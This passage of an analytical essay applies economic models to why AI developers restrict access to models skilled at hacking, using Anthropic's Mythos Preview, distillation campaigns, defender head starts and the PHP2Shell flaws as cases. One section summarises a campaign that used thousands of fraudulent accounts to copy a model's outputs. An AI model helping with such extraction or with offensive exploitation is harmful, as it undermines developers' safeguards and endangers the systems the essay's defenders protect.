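- U is the future profit from users who leave for a rival and don't come back.

The public is better off with the restriction when

H > B

H is the expected harm avoided, which is the reduction in the chance of an attack multiplied by the damage the attack would do. B is the benefit that restricting access prevents, such as a bank finding a flaw in its payment software.

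The two inequalities share no terms, so a restriction can benefit the developer and harm the public, or the reverse. Liability connects them loosely. If courts made developers pay for all the harm their models caused, L would equal H, but a robbed bank will struggle to trace the attack to one model's answers.

Some developers also care about the public for its own sake. If a developer values each dollar of net public benefit as much as w dollars of its own, we can add w × (H − B) to the left side. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, explains that the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests with its public purpose and the interests of people it affects. This implies that w is above zero but doesn't show how large it is.

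### What open access is worth

Revenue is the most obvious reason to let everyone use a model. According to Parekh, Anthropic's filing shows that it earned $11.6 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and spent 48 cents of every dollar on computing. The company has also committed to about $800 billion in computing costs. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that its customers have made no such commitment and can leave at any time. Anthropic therefore needs to sell its best models.

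Losing users could cost even more than losing six months of sales. In the Bloomberg interview *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), the interviewer remarked that a programmer can switch from Claude to a rival in an afternoon. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never relied on customers staying out of habit and that model quality mattered most. A developer that withholds its best model has to compete on quality with its second-best.

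Milder access rules can also drive customers away. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, then grew 45% in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists the data-retention rule for Fable among the reasons for the slowdown, along with unpopular Opus models and the strength of OpenAI's Astra.

The value of the feedback a developer loses is harder to estimate. A few hundred organisations doing security work will not show it how a model handles a patient's question or a student's essay, and they may not show it much about misuse either. OpenAI prepared for people to use GPT-3 for political propaganda but found them using it for spam promoting dubious medical products, which it would probably have missed if it had given access only to a few carefully chosen partners. A developer that restricts a model until its safeguards are ready may therefore have less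 of the data it needs to build them.

Open access can also help with recruitment, since many engineers want to work on products that people use. But restriction may attract people who worry about what AI could do, so it could help or hurt recruitment overall.

Finally, a developer may believe that wide access is fairer. A small bank has as much right to defend itself as a large one, and a company that keeps its best model for itself and its partners gains power over everyone else. Jeremy Howard went further in June, arguing that a company wanting to slow AI down should stop using its top model for frontier research and give everyone else access (quoted in Willison, 2026, *13 posts tagged “claude-mythos”*). Howard does not want a slowdown, but thinks this would avoid "a dangerous power imbalance".

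Believing in openness can serve a developer's interests as much as believing in caution. Universe of AI, a newsletter, describes a leaked OpenAI memo that accused Anthropic of building its strategy on fear, restriction and control by a small elite. The same memo claimed that OpenAI had more computing power, which makes wide access easier to offer.

### Four possible outcomes

All the numbers in this example are invented. They are in millions of dollars and cover six months. The two developers differ only in how badly they need the computing power that a restriction would free.

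| | Short of computing power | Has computing power to spare |
|---|---|---|
| C, computing power freed | 120 | 20 |
| D, delay to copying | 60 | 60 |
| G, reputation and goodwill | 30 | 30 |
| L, liability avoided | 20 | 20 |
| **Total gains** | **230** | **130** |
| R, lost revenue | 140 | 140 |
| F, lost feedback | 20 | 20 |
| U, lost users | 40 | 40 |
| **Total losses** | **200** | **200** |
| **Net result of restricting** | **+30** | **−70** |

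Suppose a major attack would cost the public $10 billion, and restricting the model would cost the public $250 million in lost benefits. If the model is much better at hacking than existing tools, restricting it might cut the chance of such an attack from 6% to 2%. H is then 4% of $10 billion, or $400 million, and the public gains $150 million. If the model is barely better than free tools, the chance might fall only from 6% to 5%. H is then $100 million, and the public loses $150 million.

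| | Much better than existing tools (public +150) | Barely better than free tools (public −150) |
|---|---|---|
| Short of computing power (developer +30) | It restricts the model, and the public gains | It restricts the model, and the public loses |
| Has computing power to spare (developer −70) | It releases a model that it should have held back | It releases the model, and the public gains from access |

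The developer's profit from restricting is the same whether or not the model is dangerous. In the top right cell, the developer can truthfully say its model can hack, but the bank still goes without a tool that would have done more good than harm.

In the bottom left cell, the public needs a restriction that would be unprofitable for the developer. The developer would restrict access only if w were above 0.47 (70 divided by 150), which means valuing the public's gain nearly half as much as its own.

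If computing power is scarce, the public loses less than the $250 million in the example, because the freed capacity serves somebody else. The example also includes only two options, but developers have others. Blocking only exploit development, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, may preserve most of the revenue while preventing much of the harm.

### When a rival doesn't wait

Now suppose that two developers, A and B, have equally dangerous models and spare computing power. If only A restricts its model, A loses 70, as before. Say that 50 of A's 140 in lost revenue goes to B, along with the 40 in lost users. B then gains 90.

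If both developers restrict access, neither loses customers to the other. Each gains 130 and loses only 90 in revenue and 20 in feedback, for a net gain of 20. The table shows each result relative to both releasing.

| | B restricts | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A restricts | A +20, B +20 | A −70, B +90 |
| A releases | A +90, B −70 | A 0, B 0 |

The developers face a prisoner's dilemma. Both prefer restricting together to releasing together, but neither can count on the other to restrict. A does better by releasing whether B restricts (90 instead of 20) or releases (0 instead of −70). The same is true for B, so both release. If A alone restricted, it would also protect almost nobody, because a thief could use B's model.

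Joint restriction is stable when neither developer can gain by breaking ranks, which could happen in several ways.

If both developers are short of computing power, each gains 30 if it alone restricts access and 120 if both do. A developer that kept access open while the other restricted it would gain at most 90, and probably less, because it could not serve all the new customers. Both will therefore restrict access without any agreement, even if their models are harmless.

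Repeated decisions can also encourage cooperation. If failing to cooperate once ends the cooperation for good, a developer gives up 20 in every later round to get 90 now. Cooperation is then worth it if the two developers expect at least four and a half rounds on average. Developers release models often enough for that, but a company that expects to take a decisive lead may not care about later rounds.

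Reputation may also discourage a rival from releasing. In the Bloomberg interview, Amodei described a "race to the top" in which companies that behave well make the others look bad until they adopt the same standards. If a lone releaser lost more than 70 by looking bad, it would restrict as well. But if both companies release, neither looks worse than the other, so that outcome remains stable too. Amodei's strategy therefore needs enough companies to restrict access first.

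Anthropic seems unwilling to act alone on the pace of AI development. Mowshowitz interprets its filing to mean that it will unilaterally accept evaluators inside the company but wants the rest of Amodei's plan to apply across the industry. The table shows why a company might sincerely support a rule that it would not follow alone.

### Rules that bind everyone

A law can penalise every release, whatever the other developer does. In the example, an expected penalty above 70 makes restriction the better choice for both developers. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it, so if regulators catch only half of all violations, the fine has to exceed 140.

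With such a law, each developer gains 20 instead of nothing. They would gain the same 20 even if the models were harmless, and their customers would be worse off without access. So someone outside both companies has to estimate H and B before making the rule, and re-estimate them as other tools improve.

A third developer that the law doesn't cover can undo much of this. If a foreign company publishes the weights of a similar model, customers and thieves can both use that instead. Open-weight models have recently been four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking, so a law that covers only American companies may not gain much more time than that.

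Unpredictable government orders also make releasing a model riskier for a developer. After the June ban on Fable 5, Fortune (2026) reported cloud analyst David Linthicum's view that such orders have a "chilling effect" on research. OpenAI might now hesitate to launch its next model for fear of losing billions in revenue. Without a published rule, a developer facing the threat of a sudden order can't tell which models are safe to release, so the threat can discourage harmless releases along with dangerous ones.

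### Was Anthropic short of computing power?

*Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it restricted Mythos Preview purely for safety. Sceptics suspected that the company could not have handled the demand.

Ben Thompson made the most detailed version of this argument in Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*. Once a company has paid for its chips, the electricity to run them is comparatively cheap, so it will run them all the time. Serving one customer then means not serving another, so the real cost of a release is its opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use of the chips. Thompson cites Microsoft, which could have met expectations for its cloud business but used the chips for its own products.

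Anthropic was already struggling to serve its existing models. Thompson argued that a wider release of Mythos Preview would have made this much worse, particularly on subscriptions that don't charge for each use. But he also wrote that if this model was not a major threat, a later one would be, and he supported using Mythos Preview to fix flaws first.

The shortage is well documented. *Anthropic's Capacity Crisis* (LongYield, 2026) reports that in late March, Anthropic tightened usage limits on weekday mornings and early afternoons in the eastern US. Two weeks after the Mythos announcement, *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (Axios, 2026) described periodic outages.

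Anthropic itself also appears to have connected cost to the release. In March, a misconfigured website exposed drafts of a post about the new model. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reports that the drafts called the model "very expensive for us to serve" and said Anthropic was working to make it much more efficient before any general release. The drafts also warned about hacking and described a plan to give early access to a small group that would evaluate the model's cybersecurity uses. Anthropic described the documents as early drafts, so they don't prove what it finally decided, but they strongly suggest that cost played some part in its planning.

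OpenAI promoted the capacity explanation to its investors in the week of the announcement. Ghaffary reports in *OpenAI tells investors it has computing advantage over Anthropic* that OpenAI put its 2025 capacity at 1.9 gigawatts and estimated Anthropic's at 1.4. It expected to have more than 10 gigawatts in 2027, compared with 7 or 8 for Anthropic. "Compute is now a product constraint," OpenAI wrote in the note.

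OpenAI's note adds little to the evidence about Mythos Preview. It is not a second, independent source for the claim about Mythos, because OpenAI cited an earlier report by Thompson. OpenAI was also trying to impress investors, and its figures for Anthropic were estimates.

Amodei has replied that the model used only a tiny fraction of Anthropic's computing power. This is plausible, since even if Glasswing partners had spent all $100 million in credits during the second quarter, that would have equalled less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue for the quarter.

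However, the fraction was small because few people had access. The capacity explanation depends on how much computing power the model would have used if everyone could have bought it. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much per token as Opus. If the price difference reflects the computing power each model needed, and customers had moved a tenth of their tokens to Mythos Preview, total demand for Anthropic's computing power would have risen by 40%. A company that was already limiting use at peak hours could not easily have met this demand.

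The increase could also have been much smaller. On one test of difficult web research, Mythos Preview needed about a fifth as many tokens as Opus 4.6, so a finished task cost about the same. A high price would have put off many customers, though people tend to give a better model more work. Only Anthropic has the forecasts that could narrow the range.

Amodei gave a fuller account of the shortage in June. Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth in a year, but its revenue more than tripled in a single quarter, a pace of roughly eightyfold a year. He thought it would have been irrational to buy computing power for that much growth, and said that a company with enough demand could get more in "a month or two". This explains why Anthropic ran short without having planned badly. It also suggests that a shortage could explain a delay of about two months, the time between the Mythos announcement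 and Fable 5's release.

By then, Anthropic had agreed to rent more capacity from SpaceX, for $1.25 billion a month according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. It had also built new safeguards. Both obstacles shrank in the same two months, so the timing fits either explanation.

Anthropic's sales terms for Fable 5 are more informative. Tinycore Studios (2026) reports that subscriptions would include the model only until 22 June, after which users would pay by usage unless capacity allowed an extension. Claudefa.st (2026) reports that from 20 July, Max subscribers could use up to half their weekly limit on the model, while those on the cheaper Pro plan had to buy credits.

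These limits suggest that capacity was still tight in the summer. They also show that Anthropic could ration a model without withholding it from the public. In April, it could have sold Mythos Preview to anyone willing to pay $125 per million output tokens, with a cap on each customer's use. A shortage can therefore explain why Anthropic did not add the model to every subscription, but not why it turned away customers who would have paid full price.

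Withholding the model may still have cost Anthropic little. Amodei said that it had hurt the company commercially, according to the published summary of the Bloomberg interview, and Anthropic surely lost some sales. But its computers were already busy, so many sales of Mythos Preview would have displaced sales of Opus, and the net loss was smaller than the revenue the new model could have earned. Anthropic's total revenue more than doubled in the quarter when the restriction began.

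### Did the restriction protect Anthropic's prices?

A company can sometimes charge more by selling to fewer people, and Mythos Preview was expensive. Later prices don't fit this explanation well.

| Model | Who could use it | Price per million tokens, input / output |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Selected organisations | $25 / $125 |
| Mythos 5, June | Selected organisations | $10 / $50 |
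| Fable 5, June | Everyone | $10 / $50 |
| Mythos 5.1, September | Selected organisations | $10 / $50 |
| Fable 5.1, September | Everyone | $10 / $50 |
| Fable 5.2, November | Everyone | $8 / $40 |

If Anthropic wanted to keep its prices high through scarcity, it abandoned that approach within two months. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* lists restricted Mythos 5.1 on Amazon's cloud at the same price as the public version, so Anthropic apparently doesn't charge vetted organisations extra there for fewer safeguards. The price cut in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* suggests that these models became cheaper to run or that competition increased, but it doesn't show which.

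Anthropic did not need to restrict access to charge more than its rivals, either. Anyone could buy Fable 5, and customers paid more for it than the $5 and $30 that Forkast gives as the prices for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Thompson also argued that Anthropic could protect its prices and lower its computing costs by keeping Mythos Preview away from anyone who might copy it. He thought that Anthropic's main long-term competition would come from open models, and that distillation helps them keep up. Customers can switch to an open copy, which limits what a frontier developer can charge. Those who switch also need chips to run the copy, so they compete with the developer for a scarce supply.

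### Did Anthropic fear that rivals would copy the model?

Anthropic had good reason to worry about copying before it announced Mythos Preview. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

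Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. Outsiders can't check most of this. TechInformed reported that none of the three had yet responded publicly.

When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview publicly, it would probably have attracted copiers just as quickly.

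Mythos Preview's high price would not have kept them away. If each of the 16 million exchanges had produced 2,000 tokens, an invented but reasonable figure, the output would have cost about $4 million at that price, very little compared with the cost of developing a frontier model. Choosing customers by hand is a much better defence, because a network like the one Anthropic described, which managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts, can't easily pass itself off as Cisco or JPMorganChase.

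The restriction therefore almost certainly delayed copying, whether or not that was its purpose. But Anthropic opened Fable 5 to the public two months later with a classifier to detect distillation, and evidently considered the remaining risk of copying acceptable. So fear of copying could explain a short delay, but not a policy of permanently keeping such models from the public.

A copy without safeguards could also endanger the public, so the motive is not purely commercial. In the decision model, delaying such copies adds to both D and H.

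Anthropic has given up revenue before to keep its models out of China. Amodei said in the Bloomberg interview that cutting off access there had cost several hundred million dollars, then a significant share of the company's revenue. Anthropic cites national security for the ban. The ban also makes its models harder to copy, so the company probably recovered some of that loss.

### Was it publicity?

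Paulo Shakarian, a computer scientist at Syracuse University, considered Project Glasswing good brand-building as well as a responsible safety measure. *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026), published three days after the Mythos announcement, quoted him as saying that the project "plays really well with the chief security officers of the world", who decide whether a bank may use Claude at all.

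*Anthropic's Mythos and the PR battle over AI risk* quotes Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who called the announcement a marketing post with "purposely vague language that obscures evidence" and questioned whether Anthropic was seeking investment without scrutiny. Her criticism had some merit in April, when outsiders could check very few of the flaws Anthropic said it had found. It is weaker now, because AISI's tests and the academic benchmarks have confirmed that Mythos Preview was unusually good at exploits.

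Anthropic's valuation rose from about $380 billion in April to $965 billion in June, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). This rise can't simply be credited to the publicity, because investors also saw Anthropic's revenue more than double in a quarter, which would have raised its value without any announcement about hacking.

Anyone who explains the restriction as publicity also has to explain why Anthropic needed to withhold the model to get it. Publicly releasing the best hacking model in the world would also have attracted enormous attention, and it would have brought in paying customers. Restriction adds exclusivity, and perhaps credibility, since a company seems more serious about a danger when it turns away business. Anthropic could not have served all that business anyway, which made this an attractive form of publicity.

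But Amodei's warning about Mythos may also have made officials quicker to act against Anthropic in June. The political part of G may therefore have been negative, even if the security chiefs were impressed.

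## Does restricted access protect anyone, and who bears the cost?

Whatever Anthropic's reasons for withholding Mythos Preview, the restriction protected people only if defenders used the extra months to fix flaws before attackers got equally good tools. It also set back defenders without access, who couldn't use the model to fix flaws during those months.

### When a head start helps

Suppose a new model can find 10,000 serious flaws that older tools miss. The developer gives it to selected partners, who find 2,000 flaws a month, and the people who maintain the software can fix 500 a month. Attackers get an equally good model after six months. (All these numbers are invented.)

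By then, the partners have found every flaw, but maintainers have fixed only 3,000 of them. The number fixed depends on how long the head start lasts and on whichever is slower, finding flaws or fixing them.

| | Found per month | Fixed per month | Head start | Still open when attackers catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2,000 | 500 | 6 months | 7,000 |
| Twice as much searching | 4,000 | 500 | 6 months | 7,000 |
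| Twice as much fixing | 2,000 | 1,000 | 6 months | 4,000 |
| Twice the head start | 2,000 | 500 | 12 months | 4,000 |

We also need to know what would happen without the restriction to judge whether it is worthwhile. Suppose defenders would fix 1,000 flaws a month if they all had the model, and that under the restriction they all get it after six months. A "flaw-month" is one flaw staying open for one month while attackers have an equally good model.

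| Policy | Exposure in flaw-months |
|---|---|
| Everyone gets the model at once | 50,000 |
| Partners only for six months, and attackers have to wait as long | 24,500 |
| Partners only for six months, but attackers have an equal model from the first day | 75,500 |

The restriction halves the exposure if it delays attackers, but raises it by half if it holds back only defenders. With these numbers, the restriction does more good than harm if attackers need more than about 2.7 months to catch up.

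In the example, all flaws are equally important, although repairing Windows protects far more people than repairing a small bank's payment software. A flaw also counts as fixed once a patch exists, although a patch protects only those who have installed it.

### Finding flaws became easier than fixing them

On 22 May, Anthropic reported that it and its roughly 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare had found about 400 of them in its own systems. Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

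Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws its partners had fixed in total, but it did publish figures for its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects.

| High- or critical-severity flaws in open-source projects, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's estimate | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
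| Reported to maintainers (some without a prior check) | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Maintainers had thus patched about one in seven of the serious flaws Anthropic reported to them. Across all severities, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 projects and knew of 97 patches, according to figures relayed by Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

Mythos Preview made it easy to find flaws, but people still had to do most of the work of confirming, reporting and fixing them. The maintainer has to design a repair that doesn't break other people's programs, test it and release it. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers. They were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

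The May count makes the problem look somewhat worse than it was, because most of the reports were still within the usual 90 days for repairs and Anthropic can miss repairs that a project doesn't announce. The 90 days had passed for all of these reports by late August, so a count from then would be much more informative.

Companies that fix their own code can move faster than open-source projects. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, a code-scanning product that Anthropic sells, used the public Opus 4.7 model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic did not give their severity, so the comparison with open-source software is rough. Still, it suggests that the shortage is worst where repairs depend on volunteers, and that companies without Mythos Preview could fix many flaws with public models.

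More searching for flaws would therefore have helped many open-source projects little, which is the case in the second row of the first table. In June, Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them and getting the patches installed.

### How long did the head start last?

Anthropic forecast in June 2026 that rivals would catch up within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. This was roughly right, though the first comparable model that anyone could download came out a little sooner. GPT-5.5 had already matched an early version of Mythos Preview on one AISI test, but OpenAI could monitor its users and block their requests.

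The more important date for a thief is 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. That model did about as well as Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. Defenders with access to Mythos Preview therefore had about seven months before anyone could download a comparable model.

Whether seven months was enough depends on how many of the flaws Mythos Preview found in the spring were still unfixed in November. Anthropic and its partners are best placed to publish that number.

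Some attackers were also using AI before the head start ended. According to HackingPassion, Google reported on 11 May that attackers had used AI to find a flaw in a popular server-management tool and build an attack that bypassed its two-factor authentication. Restricting Mythos Preview could keep a better tool from such attackers, but it couldn't stop them from using the tools they already had.

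A head start can also end early if an outsider gets into a partner's account. Suppose each partner independently has a 1% chance per year of letting this happen. The chance of at least one break-in within a year is then about 40% with 50 partners and about 87% with 200. Even a short list is likely to have a break-in if it lasts long enough. But the developer can close a stolen account, so a break-in that it notices within a day does much less damage than one that lasts for months. Good monitoring may therefore matter more than keeping the list short.

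### The PHP flaws

The programming language PHP runs an estimated 70% of websites. In October 2026, two flaws in it, together known as PHP2Shell, were a test of how quickly defenders could use a head start. The flaws could let a stranger take over a web server without logging in.

PHP's developers had seen signs of one of the flaws during a 2024 audit. According to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026), work on a fix kept stalling because every option might break other software or cause new problems, and nobody knew of a way to use the flaw to take over a system.

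According to *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026), Ryan Austin, a researcher at the security firm Calif, began investigating PHP with AI on 30 July and reported a working attack 12 days later, on 11 August. OpenAI independently reported the same problem that day, and the security company Wiz later submitted related findings. The public patch came out on 21 October, 71 days after Austin's report.

The PHP case is better evidence for giving capable models to defenders than for giving them to everyone. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* names GPT-5.6 Sol as the model Calif used. Sol had been public since 9 July, but Calif was working within an OpenAI programme for securing open-source software, so it may have faced fewer safeguards than ordinary customers, for whom Sol blocks nearly all advanced hacking work. Wiz also used Gemini 4 Argon, which Google did not open to the public until 13 October.

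During the 71 days, PHP's maintainers and their partners prepared patches and warned large hosting companies in confidence. The secret came out in the last few days of that period.

- **17 October:** Amazon's decoy servers recorded an apparent attempt to use one of the flaws. Amazon didn't know how the attacker had learned of it, or whether the attempt would have worked on a real server.
- **20 October:** The flaws' identification numbers began to circulate, so PHP moved the release forward by a day. Calif then published a video of its attack by mistake.
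- **21 October:** Chainguard, a company that distributes software, released a version containing the fix more than six hours before everyone else. Attackers could now study the repair to work out the flaw.

Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* OpenAI's claim that frontier AI found the flaws before attackers did. The attempt on 17 October is consistent with this, since Calif had reported its attack two months earlier. But the attempt suggests that somebody had stolen the details or found the flaw independently, so the head start may have been about to end anyway.

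Hundreds of websites went offline on 21 October, many as a precaution. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) describes mass attack activity soon after the patch came out. However, attempted attacks are much easier to count than successful ones. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) recorded attempts from nine internet addresses in the first 48 hours, but it used decoys that nobody could break into.

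Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, reports that there had been no initial wave of mass break-ins by 30 October. Whittaker credits this partly to the confidential warnings and partly to luck, because the flaws were difficult to exploit. In December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking whether the industry had overreacted.

A similar case from July suggests that the fear was reasonable. CyberInsider's *AI helped uncover WordPress wp2shell RCE now exploited in attacks* describes how Adam Kues, a researcher at Searchlight Cyber, used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to find a way to take over websites built with WordPress. WordPress patched the flaws on 17 July. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) records the first probing that same evening. Others were circulating attack code within two days, and attackers were soon exploiting the flaws on real sites.

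Both cases also show that a patch does little until people install it. Barnes (2026), in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, discusses why PHP fixes reach servers more slowly than browser updates reach users. Greig cites an estimate by Cisco's security researchers that about half of vulnerable PHP systems may never get a patch, partly because the PHP project no longer updates old versions. A longer head start would help the owners of those systems only if someone used the time to upgrade the systems.

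### Promote, manage or deny

In 2025, security researchers proposed differential access, a general framework with three strategies for shaping who gets AI hacking tools so that defenders benefit more than attackers. A developer first assesses what the model can do, then decides which security problem it wants to solve, and finally chooses which defenders to admit.

| Strategy | When it fits | What the developer does | A similar policy from 2026 |
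|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower-risk capabilities | Opens the tool widely and helps defenders adopt it, for instance with money or training | Credits for open-source developers who fix flaws |
| Manage access | Medium and higher risk | Vets users, limits what each can do and monitors them | OpenAI's Daybreak and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program |
| Deny by default | The highest risk | Admits only a few defenders, under strict security | Mythos Preview in April |

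Even the strictest version gives some defenders access. Its proponents object that developers often consider only how criminals could misuse a capability, not which defenders could use it safely. If attackers then get similar tools elsewhere, the restriction has left defenders less prepared.

Under the framework, users need stronger security to access more capable models. This is sensible because thieves would rather steal logins from users who protect them badly. But it excludes important organisations with weak defences, such as rural hospitals and small water companies, which may need help the most.

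One of the framework's suggestions solves part of this problem. A government or developer could keep the model to itself and use it to test other organisations' systems. The water company would get a list of flaws in its systems without having to guard a dangerous tool. It would still need someone to fix the flaws, and it would have to trust the tester with that list.

### Who is left out

Restricted-access programmes give some protection to a small bank that can't join them. If the bank uses Cisco's routers and Microsoft's Windows, it benefits when those companies repair their products. But no partner will check payment software that only this bank uses. The bank may also hear about new flaws later than others. Searchlight Cyber warned its customers about the WordPress flaws two days before the patch, and millions of sites were still vulnerable afterwards. This early protection probably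 harmed nobody, but it went to organisations that could pay for it.

Volunteer maintainers need time and money more than they need another list of flaws. Whittaker reports that the PHP Foundation is getting more bug reports with about the same number of contributors, and that large technology companies don't pay their share for using PHP. In June, *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs* (Moon, 2026) covered the launch of OpenAI's Patch the Planet, which helps by bringing security researchers to open-source projects. Such help is most useful if the researchers also write and test repairs.

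Excluding independent researchers may leave more flaws undiscovered than their small number would lead one to expect. Austin used knowledge of old PHP bugs to guide the model, and warned that generic prompts won't uncover every flaw. If a researcher's skill matters that much, one gifted person without an employer could find more flaws than a large company that uses the model carelessly. Anthropic and OpenAI could admit such people to the tiers that allow exploit writing by letting a software foundation vouch for them and share responsibility for monitoring them.

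Foreign defenders can lose access for reasons unrelated to their conduct, as they did under the US government's June order. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter against that order. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites Peter Swire, a former adviser to the Clinton and Obama administrations, who argues that the US damages its own security when it denies allies' critical infrastructure the best defensive tools. Allies also write software that Americans use, and a flaw in it endangers users in the US as much as those abroad.

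### Do developers now choose the winners?

Security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure. Axios argues that they now also compete on access to models, which makes Anthropic and OpenAI "kingmakers". CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks could use Mythos Preview from the first day, while competitors outside Project Glasswing had to lobby for access. A customer choosing between two security firms might reasonably prefer the one with the better model, even if the other has better staff.

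Anthropic also has a conflict of interest. It sells Claude Security, so some of the companies that apply for its restricted models compete with it. An unfair refusal would be hard to detect, because Anthropic can always cite risk and an applicant can't see how the company judged other applicants.

The charge was stronger in April than it is now. Anthropic now accepts applications instead of only picking partners, and a company it rejects can try OpenAI or Google or, since November, download K3.1 Pro. A developer's power to favour one security firm over another therefore lasts only as long as its lead over the alternatives. But that power returns with each new model, and a few months of exclusive access may be enough to win customers who stay.

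Some attempts to widen access also strengthen the companies that act as intermediaries. When Anthropic offered Mythos 5's abilities through other firms' security products, small organisations could benefit without passing Anthropic's checks, but they also became customers of the firms Anthropic had chosen.

OpenAI's plan for handling critical flaws divides this power differently. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes its five stages: confirm the flaw and build a fix, give affected organisations a head start, involve governments, warn a wider group, and help people install the patch once it is public. Early warning depends on how many others an organisation protects, how long it needs to act, and whether it can keep the information safe. OpenAI can advise, but the software's maintainers make the final decision.

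Maintainers can't decide in the same way who gets a model, because a model affects everyone's software. An outside panel could still hear appeals from rejected applicants, and developers could publish how many they reject and why. That would be slower than letting the developer decide alone, so it suits permanent programmes better than the first weeks after a dangerous discovery.

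## How can an outsider tell a safety motive from a commercial one?

An appeals panel could check whether Anthropic treated two applicants alike, but not why Anthropic restricted its model. Anthropic may not have had a single reason, because people within a company can have different ones. A security researcher may fear attacks, a finance director may worry about running out of computing power, and the chief executive may share both concerns.

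It is more useful to ask whether the company would have restricted the model if that had brought no commercial gain, and whether it would have done so if the model had been harmless.

| | Would have restricted a harmless model | Would have released a harmless model |
|---|---|---|
| **Would have restricted without commercial gain** | Either reason was enough | Safety decided |
| **Would have released without commercial gain** | Commerce decided | It took both reasons together |

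The case in the bottom right cell is easy to overlook. A developer may honestly fear attacks but hold its model back only because it is also short of chips. Its stated reason is true, but it will stop holding the model back when the new chips arrive.

The difference between the rows matters most for predicting what a developer will do next, because a company in the top row, unlike one in the bottom row, will stay cautious when caution becomes expensive.

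### What makes a signal costly

A developer in any of the four cells can say it is worried. Economists' standard way to decide when an action tells us more than words comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973). In that paper, an employer can't see how productive applicants are before hiring them, but can see how much education they have.

In Spence's example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. Reaching education level y costs the less productive workers y, in money and effort, but costs the more productive ones only y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a certain level, y\*, and 1 to everyone else. Reaching y\* therefore raises a worker's pay by 1, which is worthwhile for the less productive workers only if y\* is below 1, and for the more productive ones only if y\* is below 2. If the employer sets y\* at 1.5, only the more productive workers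 reach it, so the employer can identify them by their education even if they learned nothing useful.

Education can signal a worker's productivity because it is more costly for less productive workers. If it cost all workers the same, either everyone would get it or nobody would. An access decision is a costly signal in the same sense if it would be too expensive for a developer without the claimed motive.

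The cost of restricting access is weak evidence of a safety motive if hidden benefits make up for it. Spence allows for this in a footnote that counts other returns to education, such as status, along with the wage. For an AI developer, the other returns include saved computing power, delayed copying and good publicity. In the invented example, two developers had equally dangerous models and could have made identical announcements. The one with computing power to spare lost $70 million by restricting access, so it would do this only if it cared about something besides profit. The one short of computing power gained $30 million, so an outsider can't infer its motive from the restriction.

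Costly signals can also be wasteful. Suppose half of Spence's workers belong to each group. If nobody signals, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.5. With the bar at 1.5, the less productive workers earn 1, and the more productive ones earn 2 but spend 0.75 on education, leaving them with 1.25, so both groups are worse off. Similarly, if officials and customers admire developers for expensive restrictions, developers may restrict harmless models to earn that admiration, and users who need those models would lose access.

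Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied this idea to AI in CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (2023). They used four types of cost from Quek's political science paper *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021). The examples in this table apply those types to access decisions.

| Type | When the developer pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its word | Publishing a rule for when it will withhold a model |
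| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens later | Donating money to people who fix flaws |
| Installment costs | Repeatedly, for as long as it continues | Giving up sales each month while a model stays restricted |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can earn the money back | Building safeguards that later let it sell the model more widely |

CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions that will cause the sender to suffer a loss if it backs down. This definition fits tying hands well, but it fits donations less well, because a donation costs money even if the donor keeps every promise.

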